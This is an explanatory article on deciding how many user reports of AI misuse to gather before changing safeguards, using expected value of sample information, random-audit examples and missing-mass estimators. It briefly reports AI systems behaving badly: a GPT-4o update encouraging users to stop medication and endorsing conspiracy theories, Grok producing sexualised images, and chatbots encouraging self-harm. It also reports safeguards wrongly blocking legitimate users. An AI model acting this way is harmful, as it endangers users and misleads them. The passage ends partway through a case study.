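# Deciding how many user reports of harm to collect before changing safeguards against AI misuse

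## What do user reports measure, and what decision do they inform?

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots and image generators receive user reports, messages in which a user or an affected person states that the system did or enabled harm. Many of these reports concern misuse, which is using the system to harm others or to break the provider's rules. The provider reads reports partly to deal with the individual case and partly to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. A safeguard is any measure that enforces the content policy (the provider's rules on what people may use the system for and what it will produce), such as a refusal, a filter, an age limit or an account ban. A provider can make a mistake by tightening a safeguard on weak evidence or by waiting for better evidence. The standard way to measure the benefit of waiting in decision theory is the expected value of sample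 information (EVSI), the average gain from seeing a given sample before deciding.

Suppose a provider adds a photo-editing feature to its chatbot. In the first month, people make 10 million edits, and the provider receives 30 reports alleging that someone used the feature to make sexual images of a person without their consent. The provider can tighten the safeguard now, keep it as it is, or wait for more reports. Real cases can start with even fewer reports. In January 2026, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, said that reports about sexualised images from Grok, the AI system on the social network X, were still few but had risen from almost none to several within a couple of weeks.

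### The parts of the decision

The provider doesn't know the harm rate, which is the number of harmful uses per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. Here, the harm rate is the number of harmful edits per million edits. The losses depend on the combination of the provider's choice and the harm rate.

| | Harm rate is high | Harm rate is low |
|---|---|---|
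| Tighten now | Harm falls; some legitimate users lose out | Legitimate users lose out for little benefit |
| Keep | Harm continues | Little loss |
| Wait for more reports | Harm continues until the provider decides | The provider pays for the extra monitoring |

Waiting is really a form of keeping, with a plan to look again.

There is some evidence of how much is lost by blocking legitimate use. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of the number appealed. Some of those bans enforced terms of service or regional restrictions unrelated to misuse, and the figure omits people who wrongly lost an account but never appealed. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, found that protective mechanisms had themselves harmed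 some participants. One participant preferred the fixed disclaimer banners in Google's Gemini, which gave a warning without changing the tone of the conversation. Tightening safeguards can therefore mean a range of measures, some of which harm legitimate users much less than others.

### Where the data come from

The most direct channel is a report button inside the product. According to OpenAI's help pages, a ChatGPT user taps the thumbs-down icon under a message, selects an issue and chooses "Safety or Legal concern". A web form takes reports about shared conversations, custom chatbots and forum posts. Google requires Play store apps that generate content with AI to include a similar reporting feature. A button inside the conversation works poorly when the user is the one doing the harm, because the person harmed, such as the subject of a faked photograph, has to report it some other way.

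These reports need sorting before anyone can count them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which accompanies the company's filings under the EU's law on online platforms, states that some reported content broke a different rule from the one the reporter had selected, and some broke no rule, in which case OpenAI closed the report. Outsiders can't easily see what happens to an individual report. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, filed 20 reports through OpenAI's EU form in September 2025 from an account posing as a 13-year-old girl. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks. The test measured only replies, and staff may have read reports they didn't answer.

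Providers also look for misuse themselves. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan prompts, outputs and uploaded files. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, which are versions of its Claude models that each check ongoing conversations for a particular kind of violation. Such detection doesn't depend on user reports, but it mostly finds the kinds of misuse it was designed to detect. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known abuse images. Totals are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic's bans rose from 1.45 million in the previous half-year, according to its January 2026 figures, to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.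 Misuse may have grown, but a larger user base or a more sensitive classifier could also have caused the increase.

Public authorities receive complaints separately, but probably few of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products, in which 81% had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers technology in the US government, looked at complaints about AI chatbots in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer database. It found distressing accounts of conversations as well as complaints about throttled capacity and missing customer support, and some complainants had confused cryptocurrency services with Elon Musk's company xAI.

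Finally, there are public incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Its editors depend on journalism, so Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that it favours events that attract attention, and suspects that it overstates malicious misuse relative to less dramatic harms. An entry can also cover either one event or several that a news story grouped together. Providers hold much richer material, but they rarely share it because a written record of harm may become evidence in a lawsuit, as the database's founder explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). Companies instead collect complaints and bug reports without labelling them as incidents.

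Wei and Heim offer a framework with seven dimensions for comparing such systems, which they drew from reporting practice in nine safety-critical industries. The right-hand column applies the dimensions to the photo-editing provider's report button.

| Dimension | Options | The report button |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Users to a provider, citizens to an agency, companies to an agency, and other pairings | Users to the provider |
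| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, harm event | Near misses and harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Internal review, a form of audit |

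These choices affect the number of reports even when the amount of harm stays the same. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm, so a channel open only to harm events would have collected less than a fifth as many reports. Copying a good design doesn't guarantee as many reports. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that NASA runs for aviation staff, has received over 2 million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar scheme for the railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined it.

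### What 30 reports say about the harm rate

A count of genuine reports reflects several quantities multiplied together:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of harmful uses that lead to a report. If every harmful edit led to one report, 30 reports from 10 million edits would mean 30 harmful edits, or 3 per million. If only one in a hundred did, the same 30 reports would mean 3,000 harmful edits, or 300 per million. Mistaken and malicious reports add further error to the count.

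The provider still learns something from the 30 reports and can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much. The provider starts with a prior for each possibility, which is the probability it gives that possibility before seeing the data. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of getting those data if that possibility were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each result is a posterior, the probability of that possibility after seeing the data.

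Take a simplified version with two possibilities: the feature has a serious misuse problem or a minor one. From experience with earlier features, the provider gives "serious" a prior of 20%. It also estimates that a feature with a serious problem has a 60% chance of drawing 30 or more reports in its first month, against 15% for a feature with a minor problem. (These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Then

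P(serious | 30 or more reports) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

Out of 100 such features, 20 would have a serious problem, and 12 of those would draw 30 or more reports. The other 80 would have a minor problem, and 12 of those would as well. If a provider knows only that a feature has drawn 30 or more reports, its problem is equally likely to be serious or minor.

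The result here depends mostly on the likelihoods, which depend on how people behave when they report. Suppose a newspaper had run a story about the feature that month and linked to the report form. Thirty reports would then be unsurprising whether the problem was serious or minor. If the chance of receiving them were 80% for a serious problem and 50% for a minor one, the posterior would be only about 29%, because the same number of reports would carry much less information.

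### Is it happening, how often, and would more reports matter?

People who argue over a batch of reports are often answering different questions. One report that the provider has checked and confirmed is enough to show that harm is occurring, but estimating how often it occurs is much harder. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) illustrates the difficulty, although it concerns mental health harms linked to chatbot use, which are mostly distinct from misuse. The study analysed 185 accounts submitted through a support group's website, 95 of them first-hand. Raters judged that 102 (55%) described something consistent with delusional beliefs, and four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. These accounts are a strong reason to investigate, but the 55% is a share of the accounts people chose to submit, so it can't be used to estimate the share of chatbot users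 who develop delusions. The study presents its findings as preliminary signal detection and states that they neither estimate prevalence nor prove causation.

Raw totals can also mislead. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US child-protection centre in the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number. We can't infer that abuse is more common on OpenAI's service without knowing how much each service was used and roughly how hard each company looked for abuse. Vaccine monitoring partly addresses this problem with a baseline. Some people fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence, so analysts of the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System look for conditions reported unusually often. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use that system as one model for AI reporting in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

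A provider can be very unsure of the harm rate and still have no use for more reports if they wouldn't change its decision. At the start of the month in the photo-editing example, the provider puts the probability of a serious problem at 20%. If 30 or more reports arrive that month, the probability rises to 50%. If fewer arrive, Bayes' rule lowers it to about 10.5%. The provider's decision depends on its action threshold, the probability of serious harm above which changing the safeguard has the lower expected loss. If it considers this harm so grave that its threshold is 10%, both results are above the threshold, and it should tighten the safeguard on day one. If its threshold is 30%, it tightens the safeguard if 30 or more reports arrive and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

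Dai and colleagues include a similar requirement in their proposal. A reporting system meets their definition only if some patterns in the reports would lead its operator to act. They contrast vaccine monitoring with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned for a reply. As far as they know, patterns across those complaints have never led to enforcement or legislation, although academics have found worrying patterns in the data.

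More reports can also change which safeguard makes sense, which a single cut-off doesn't account for. In the early months of COVID-19 vaccination, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, which was first discussed as a risk for everyone. Dai and colleagues recount that later analysis of the vaccine reports traced the raised risk to younger men. If most of the photo-editing reports involved one type of image or newly opened accounts, the provider could restrict those and leave other edits alone.

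## How is the value of more observations calculated before they are collected?

A provider can estimate the value of waiting for more reports by listing the results that might arrive, working out what it would do after each one, and averaging how much better off it would be than if it decided today. This is called preposterior analysis because the provider does it before the new reports arrive, using the posteriors that those reports could produce.

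The method comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for decision makers who can buy more evidence before they commit to a decision. Raiffa drew such problems for his students as a tree with four steps. The decision maker chooses an experiment, such as a sample of a certain size, and chance determines the result. The decision maker then chooses an act, and finally the true state of affairs becomes known. A provider following this scheme decides how many conversations to review, sees how many are harmful, chooses whether to tighten the safeguard, and then faces whatever harm occurs that month. The analyst works backwards from the end of the tree.

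Health economists now use the method to decide whether a health system should adopt a treatment or pay for another trial first. ISPOR, a professional society in that field, published two guides to it. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) explains the ideas, and *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the formulas and algorithms. The mathematics is not specific to medicine. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* points out that the methods work for any problem that can be expressed as a decision under uncertainty.

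### An example with two possible harm rates

Suppose a chatbot handles one million conversations a month. The provider knows about one kind of misuse and thinks it is either rare, with 100 harmful uses a month, or common, with 1,000. It gives "common" a prior of 30%. Each harmful use costs $1,000, counting the harm to victims as well as to the company. A tighter safeguard would stop all of them but would cost $400,000 a month, mostly in lost legitimate use. The provider is deciding for the coming month only. (The figures are fictional.)

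| | Rare (70%) | Common (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $370,000 |
| Tighten | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The expected cost of leaving the safeguard unchanged is 0.7 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $370,000. That is $30,000 less than the cost of tightening it, so a provider that had to decide now should leave it unchanged.

It's a close call. If p is the probability that the misuse is common, the two options cost the same when

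$100,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000,000 × p = $400,000

which gives p = 1/3. This is the provider's action threshold, and its prior of 30% is only just below it.

The most questionable input is probably the $1,000 per harmful use. Raiffa and Schlaifer require only a common unit in which the decision maker can add up all the consequences, and it need not be money. The director of a clinic might count patients cured, for example. For a consequence with no market price, they suggest asking how much one would pay to avoid it. If the answer here were $2,000, the threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/9, and the provider should tighten safeguards immediately.

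### The value of knowing the truth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning the truth before deciding. Write C(d, θ) for the cost of option d when the truth is θ, E for an average over the possible truths, and min for the cost of the cheapest option. Then

EVPI = min E[C(d, θ)] − E[min C(d, θ)]

Rothery and colleagues write the same formula with payoffs to maximise instead of costs to minimise. The first term is the expected cost of the best choice on present knowledge, here $370,000. The second is the expected cost if the provider learns the truth before choosing the cheaper option. It would keep the current safeguards if the misuse were rare, at a cost of $100,000, and tighten them if it were common, at a cost of $400,000. The expected cost is therefore 0.7 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $400,000 = $190,000, so EVPI is $370,000 − $190,000 = $180,000.

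A quicker calculation gives the same number. Without more information, the provider would keep its current safeguards, which is a mistake only if the misuse is common. The probability of that is 30%, and keeping the safeguards would then cost $600,000 more than tightening them, so the expected cost of the mistake is $180,000.

No set of reports, however large or good, can be worth more than this for the month's decision. Fenwick and colleagues therefore recommend calculating EVPI first and stopping there if the research would cost more than that. If it would cost less, the research might be worthwhile, but EVPI alone can't show that it is, because no real study removes all doubt.

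The total also depends on how many decisions the information will improve. In Fenwick and colleagues' worked example, perfect information about three treatments is worth 2 units of health per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, with some discounting of later benefits, that comes to 943 units, or about $47 million at $50,000 a unit. They warn that the number of years chosen can greatly affect the results, and that published studies rarely justify their choice. If the chatbot provider's misuse rate stayed the same for six months, the EVPI would be about six times as large, but a provider that replaces its model every few months can't assume the rate will stay the same.

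### The value of a random audit

The provider can't learn the truth, but it can review some conversations. EVSI is the average gain from seeing such a sample first. If X stands for the data, then

EVSI = min E[C(d, θ)] − E[min E[C(d, θ) | X]]

The inner average uses the posterior after seeing X. The outer average covers every result X might have, because the provider has to value the sample before seeing it. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes EVSI as the expected reduction in expected loss.

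Suppose the provider runs a random audit, reviewing 2,000 of last month's conversations drawn at random, whether or not anyone reported them, and its reviewers recognise every harmful use they see. On average the audit will find 0.2 harmful uses if the misuse is rare and 2 if it is common. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of finding none is therefore e^(−0.2), or 81.9%, if the misuse is rare and e^(−2), or 13.5%, if it is common. The provider can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the misuse is to be common, given what the audit finds.

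| Harmful uses found | Chance if rare | Chance if common | Overall chance | Posterior for "common" | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 13.5% | 61.4% | 6.6% | Keep |
| One or more | 18.1% | 86.5% | 38.6% | 67.2% | Tighten |

Finding even one harmful use would raise the probability of "common" to 41%, above the threshold of 1/3, so the provider should tighten the safeguards if it finds any.

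Without the audit, the provider would have left the safeguard unchanged, so the audit changes the outcome only when it leads the provider to tighten the safeguard. If the misuse is common, tightening saves $600,000, which adds 0.3 × 0.865 × $600,000, or about $156,000, to the audit's expected value. If the misuse is rare, tightening wastes $300,000, which subtracts 0.7 × 0.181 × $300,000, or about $38,000. The EVSI is the difference, about $118,000.

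At $10 a conversation, the audit costs $20,000. Subtracting this from the EVSI gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), about $98,000. Raiffa and Schlaifer called this the expected net gain of sampling. A positive ENBS is enough to justify a study, as Conti and Claxton (2008) explain in *Dimensions of Design Space*, whereas an EVPI above the cost is necessary but not sufficient. The cost should include any harm that continues while the provider waits. There is no such harm here because reviewers finish the audit before the month begins.

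### Information that can't change the choice

If tightening the safeguards cost only $50,000 a month, it would be cheaper than keeping the current ones even if misuse were rare. The provider should then tighten them however common misuse is. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) would be zero, because even a complete and accurate count of harmful uses wouldn't change the decision.

Evidence can also change a provider's beliefs but have no value for a decision because it wouldn't change what the provider does. The photo-editing provider with a threshold of 10% would tighten its safeguards whether or not 30 reports arrived, so the month's reports had an EVSI of zero for that decision.

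The provider can't expect evidence to raise or lower its estimate on average. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (Chávez and Henrion, 1994) uses the rule that posteriors average to the prior. In the audit, the estimate has a 61.4% chance of falling to 6.6% and a 38.6% chance of rising to 67.2%, which average to the original 30%. The audit's value comes from the spread between these outcomes, which is wide enough to move the estimate well past the provider's threshold.

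For the same reason, the unknowns a provider is most unsure about may not be the ones to study. Next month's electricity bill may be very hard to predict, but if it will be the same under either safeguard, predicting it better won't help the provider choose between them. Chávez and Henrion note that a variable can be strongly correlated with the final outcome and still have no effect on which option is best. To check whether learning about an unknown could change the choice, analysts can calculate the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the EVPI for one unknown, or one group of unknowns, at a time.

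According to a theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, it is strictly better to look at more evidence before deciding if that evidence is free and could change the decision. Few providers get evidence for free, since reviewing reports takes staff time and harm can continue in the meantime.

The calculated value of an audit depends heavily on the prior. If the provider had given "common" a prior of 5% instead of 30%, the same 2,000-conversation audit would be worth about $13,000, less than the $20,000 it costs. A provider that is too sure its product is safe will therefore tend to conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. Raiffa and Schlaifer encountered overconfidence when, in the years around their book, they asked engineers and marketing specialists for ranges that should have contained the true value half the time. Raiffa recalls that the ranges contained it only about a third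 of the time. It would be sensible for a provider to repeat the calculation with a few different priors before rejecting an audit.

### How large should the audit be?

The provider can repeat the calculation for audits of different sizes, each time using the best rule for when to tighten.

| Conversations reviewed | Tighten if the audit finds | EVSI | Cost of review | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
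| 500 | 1 or more | $61,000 | $5,000 | $56,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 or more | $94,000 | $10,000 | $84,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 or more | $118,000 | $20,000 | $98,000 |
| 4,000 | 2 or more | $151,000 | $40,000 | $111,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 or more | $174,000 | $100,000 | $74,000 |
| 20,000 | 8 or more | $180,000 | $200,000 | −$20,000 |

EVSI rises quickly and then flattens as it approaches the EVPI of $180,000. The first conversation is worth about $159. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 conversations adds only about $5,500, or 55 cents per conversation, because with 10,000 the provider already makes the right choice almost always.

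The best audit size is about 3,800 conversations, with an ENBS of about $111,000. Any size between 3,000 and 5,000 comes within about $7,000 of that, so there is little reason to be precise. An audit of 4,000 conversations improves on one of 2,000 partly because the provider can wait for a second harmful use before tightening safeguards, which cuts the chance of a false alarm from 18% to 6%.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also give a shortcut for ruling out large samples. Sampling is never worth more than the loss it could remove. At first that loss is the whole EVPI, so an audit costing $10 a conversation can't be worth running beyond 18,000 conversations. Once the provider calculates that 2,000 conversations would leave an expected loss of about $62,000, it can also rule out spending more than $62,000 beyond the cost of those 2,000, which lowers the limit to about 8,200 conversations in total.

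The table also shows why a provider can't value several sources of evidence separately and add up the results. An audit of 2,000 conversations is worth $118,000, but two such audits together are worth $151,000, not $236,000. Conti and Claxton show the same effect with zanamivir, a flu drug. Researchers could run a full trial, a trial of clinical results only, a study of how the disease progresses, or a survey of patients' quality of life. Because each study affects how much the others would add, Conti and Claxton choose the sizes of all of them together. A provider that pays for both random audits and staff to read user reports has to set the two budgets together for the same reason.

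### Calculating EVSI by simulation

With two possible truths and a simple count, EVSI takes a few lines of arithmetic. A realistic model has many more unknowns, such as the harm done by each misuse, the share of it that a safeguard would stop, and the cost to legitimate users. Analysts then usually turn to Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces exact averages with averages over many random draws. Applied to the 2,000-conversation audit, the procedure in Rothery and colleagues' guide works like this:

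1. Draw a possible truth from the prior, so that "common" comes up 30% of the time.
2. Simulate the audit under that truth by drawing a count from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.2 or 2.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn the count into a posterior, ignoring the truth drawn in step 1, since the provider wouldn't know it.
4. Calculate the expected cost of each option under that posterior, and record the lower one.
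5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, for example 10,000, and average the recorded costs.
6. Subtract that average from $370,000, the expected cost of deciding now.

With 10,000 repetitions the answer will usually be within about $2,500 of the exact figure.

Step 3 can be slow in larger models. When no simple formula gives the posterior, the computer has to run a second simulation inside every repetition of the first. Ten thousand draws inside each of ten thousand repetitions means 100 million runs of the model. Kunst and colleagues report that such calculations could take weeks or months, which is one reason analysts often stopped at EVPI. Their paper compares four faster methods, all available for the statistical language R. In one of them, which uses regression, the analyst simulates many pairs of a possible truth and a possible dataset, then fits a curve that predicts each option's payoff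 from a summary of the data, such as the number of harmful uses found. The curve's predictions replace the inner simulation.

The usual textbook version of step 2 assumes that the observations are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next, and unbiased, so that over many repetitions their average equals the quantity being measured. A random audit comes close to meeting this assumption. Every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the harm rate in the sample will on average match the harm rate in the product, provided that reviewers recognise harm. User reports don't meet the assumption, because people choose whether to send them. Rothery and colleagues recommend building any expected measurement bias and missing data into the simulated datasets, so the definition of EVSI still holds for biased data, but the textbook version of the calculation doesn't.

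### Can the calculation value the discovery of a new kind of harm?

A more basic objection to using EVSI for user reports is that it gives no value to discovering unforeseen kinds of misuse. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method begins with a list of the states of the world that the decision maker believes possible. The chatbot provider's list has two, and both concern a kind of misuse it already knows about. Suppose a report revealed that people were using the chatbot to forge eviction notices, which nobody at the company had considered. The calculation would have given that discovery no value in advance, because it could not change the probability of either state on the list.

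This would be a serious omission, because advocates of reporting systems regard discovery as one of the systems' main benefits. Dai and colleagues argue that reports from individuals reveal "unknown unknowns". Their leading example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users posted conversations in which the updated chatbot encouraged them to stop taking medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI hadn't identified the problem beforehand, and it withdrew the update about a week later. This was a fault in the model's behaviour, not misuse, but people can discover new forms of misuse in the same way. The posts were useful mainly because they showed what the chatbot was doing, and a precise estimate of how often it happened would have added little to the decision to withdraw the update.

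Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the example has limits. The fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots, so news of it spread easily on social media. A less striking fault that affected a small group might never have reached OpenAI this way. Dai and colleagues see this as a reason to build proper reporting systems, and it seems to support their view that discovery is valuable.

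The provider can answer much of the objection by adding a state to its list for whatever it has missed, even if it doesn't know what that is. Rothery and colleagues warn that ignoring doubts about a model's structure is equivalent to assuming the model is perfect. They suggest expressing such doubts as extra quantities in the model where possible.

Suppose the provider thinks there is a 5% chance that an unlisted harm occurs 50 times a month and costs $1 million a month in total. The safeguard under discussion wouldn't affect this harm, but the provider could stop it for $100,000 after finding it. Finding it would therefore save $900,000. We can compare how likely the audit and the user reports are to find it, assuming that staff would recognise it from one example.

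| | Expected number of examples seen | Chance of finding the harm | Value of possible discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 2,000 conversations | 0.1 | 9.5% | About $4,300 |
| User reports, if 1 in 50 harmful uses leads to one | 1 | 63% | About $28,400 |

The last column is the 5% chance that the harm exists, times the chance of finding it, times the $900,000 saved. These amounts can be added to the value of learning about the known misuse because the two problems are separate in this example.

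Reports have a much better chance of finding the harm here, because they can come from any of the million conversations, whereas the audit covers only 2,000. To have the same chance, an audit would need to cover 20,000 conversations, which would cost $200,000. So even a provider that trusts random audits more for measuring a harm rate has a reason to keep reading reports. This advantage would disappear if the victims never noticed the harm or had no way to report it. Automated review could also reduce the advantage. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic system that groups large batches of conversations by similarity and has Claude label the groups, partly to find uses that nobody had anticipated.

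### Estimating the chance of something new

The 5% in this example is a guess, but past reports contain some evidence about how much remains undiscovered. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the same kind of problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their estimator is very simple. If someone has drawn n items and sorted them by type, the chance that the next item will be of a type not yet seen is approximately

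number of types seen exactly once / n

Suppose the provider has sorted 200 reports by type of harm, and 6 of them are the only reports of their type. The Good–Turing estimate is 6/200, so the next report has about a 3% chance of describing a new type of harm. This is reasonable because each of those 6 reports would have described a new type if it had arrived last, while the other 194 would not have.

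Biologists use the same idea to decide how many more genomes to sequence in order to find most of the remaining genetic variants. A provider could likewise ask how many new types to expect from a further batch of reports. An extension called the Good–Toulmin estimator, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets out, gives

expected new types = t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + t³ × (types seen three times) − …

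where t is the size of the new batch relative to the old one. Suppose that besides the 6 types seen once, the provider has 3 types seen twice, 1 seen three times, and the rest seen at least ten times. For another 100 reports, t is 0.5, and the estimate is 3 − 0.75 + 0.125, or about 2.4 new types. The formula works well for batches up to the size of the original sample but can become unstable beyond that. It can help with planning the next month or two of reports, but not the next two years.

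A provider can also use the estimate to choose where to look. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) presents an algorithm that repeatedly picks which of several sources to query, based on an estimate of each source's chance of producing something new. The algorithm counts only items of interest. Without that restriction, a user report about a previously unknown billing error would count as a discovery. A provider that counted only serious harms could compare user reports, random audits and conversations flagged by classifiers, and send its reviewers where new harms seem most likely.

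The estimate depends on assumptions that user reports may not meet. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Reports aren't independent when a news story prompts fifty people to report the same thing, and a new product feature changes the distribution. Even with independent draws, the estimate doesn't always converge on the right answer as the sample grows. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can do so for every possible distribution. The result also depends on how finely staff sort the reports. If they split "forged documents" into forged leases, forged payslips and forged court orders, they will have more types with a single report and a higher estimate. The 3% is best treated as a rough guide to whether new types of report are becoming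 rarer.

### What still has no price

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability of finding something new, but calculating EVSI also requires an estimate of how much the discovery would save. If reading a report costs $10 and has a 3% chance of revealing a new type, discovery alone justifies the cost when finding a new type saves more than about $333 on average. The provider could estimate that average from the new types it found in the past. But most of those may have been trivial, and much of the expected value could lie in one rare and very serious harm that has never appeared in its records. The provider has to use judgement to estimate how bad that harm would be, because the data can't be used to measure it.

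The list of options is incomplete in the same way as the list of harms. In the example, the provider could stop the unlisted harm for $100,000, but a real provider would have to price a safeguard that nobody has designed against a misuse that nobody has described. Raiffa and Schlaifer accepted this kind of limit. They thought that decision makers must choose which actions to consider by intuition, and should then use formal methods only where they expect them to be worthwhile.

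Dai and colleagues also give a reason for collecting reports that doesn't depend on better decisions by the provider. They argue that people affected by an AI system deserve to have its builders take their concerns seriously, much as citizens should be able to object to what a government does after an election. EVSI doesn't count this benefit, so a report that only confirmed what the provider already knew would have an EVSI of zero, even if its sender had a strong claim to an answer.

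## Which harms get reported, and which do not?

The comparison between user reports and a random audit used a guess that one in 50 harmful uses leads to a report. If the true figure were one in 5,000, reports would be a much poorer way of finding new harms, and a low count would be falsely reassuring. Researchers have measured reporting rates in medicine, consumer fraud and social media, and found that they range from about one in three to fewer than one in 10,000.

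Harm can be far more widespread than reports suggest, as it was with Grok. In January 2026, Australia's eSafety regulator had received several reports of sexualised images from the system. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour at the time. We can't calculate a reporting rate from these numbers, because the reports cover one country and the estimate covers the world, and some of the images may not have shown real people.

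### From a harmful use to a counted report

Suppose someone uses the photo-editing chatbot to make a nude image of a colleague. The provider will receive a report only if the colleague or someone else notices the image, realises which AI system made it, knows where to complain and thinks it worth the trouble. The provider's staff then have to recognise the report as genuine and count it only once. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar funnel for public incident databases and point out that the biases at each stage multiply.

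The table compares this misuse with a product fault, in which a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about medicine. Each percentage is the share of cases that get past that step, out of those that got past the steps above it. (The figures are invented.)

| Step | Dangerous advice to a user | Fake nude image of a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 80% | 30% |
| They connect it to the right AI system | 95% | 50% |
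| They know where to report it | 50% | 20% |
| They think a report is worthwhile | 20% | 40% |
| The provider accepts and counts the report | 90% | 90% |
| Reporting rate | 6.8% | 1.1% |

The user who gets bad advice knows where it came from and has a report button on the screen. The person who makes the fake image got what they wanted and has no reason to report it. Their colleague may never see the image, or may assume that somebody made it by hand. Even a colleague who suspects AI may never have used the chatbot and may not know that it has a report form. Most victims of misuse therefore never reach the point of deciding whether to complain, although those who do are probably more willing to, which is why the table gives them 40% at that step.

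Some victims can't find out which system to complain about. According to Booth, more than a third of the entries in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, explains that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, the coverage implicates Meta but doesn't identify the tool used to make it. Other misuse has no victim who could complain. If someone uses a chatbot to write a phishing email and the recipient deletes it, the provider will probably never hear about it.

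The harms that reach the news differ from those that users report. Hoffmann describes a bias towards dramatic events, and Mengesha and colleagues also expect incident databases to favour English-speaking victims who talk publicly about what happened. They expect the databases to miss slow harm that affects many people slightly, such as when a lender's model gives people lower credit scores because of where they live, in a country where few people speak English. A provider may therefore receive few reports of a kind of misuse that is prominent in the databases.

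### The count formula

The count formula from the first section left out mistaken, malicious and repeated reports. With these added as false reports, it becomes

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate + false reports

Suppose 50 in every million photo edits are harmful and 5% of harmful edits lead to a report. Ten million edits would then include 500 harmful ones and produce 25 genuine reports. If the provider also received 5 false reports, the total would be 30. The same total could come from more harm and a lower reporting rate.

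Comparing two periods can help. If false reports are few, then

growth in reports = growth in exposure × growth in harm rate × growth in reporting rate

where each growth figure is the later value divided by the earlier one. If the reporting rate stays the same, its growth is 1 and it drops out, so the provider can track the harm rate without knowing what share of harm it hears about. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals for this reason.

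Their framework begins with a precisely worded question, of the form "among these people or systems, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen per year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of indirect sources and then experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst gives no estimate. The two trends together put the harm into one of four categories:

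| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is "unclassifiable".

### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

The main case study concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. This is a fault in the chatbot's behaviour, not misuse, but OpenAI has published enough data about it for outsiders to attempt an estimate.

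They started with the AI Incident Database, using a language model to search for matching entries. It found 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then estimated the true number of harmful conversations in three steps:

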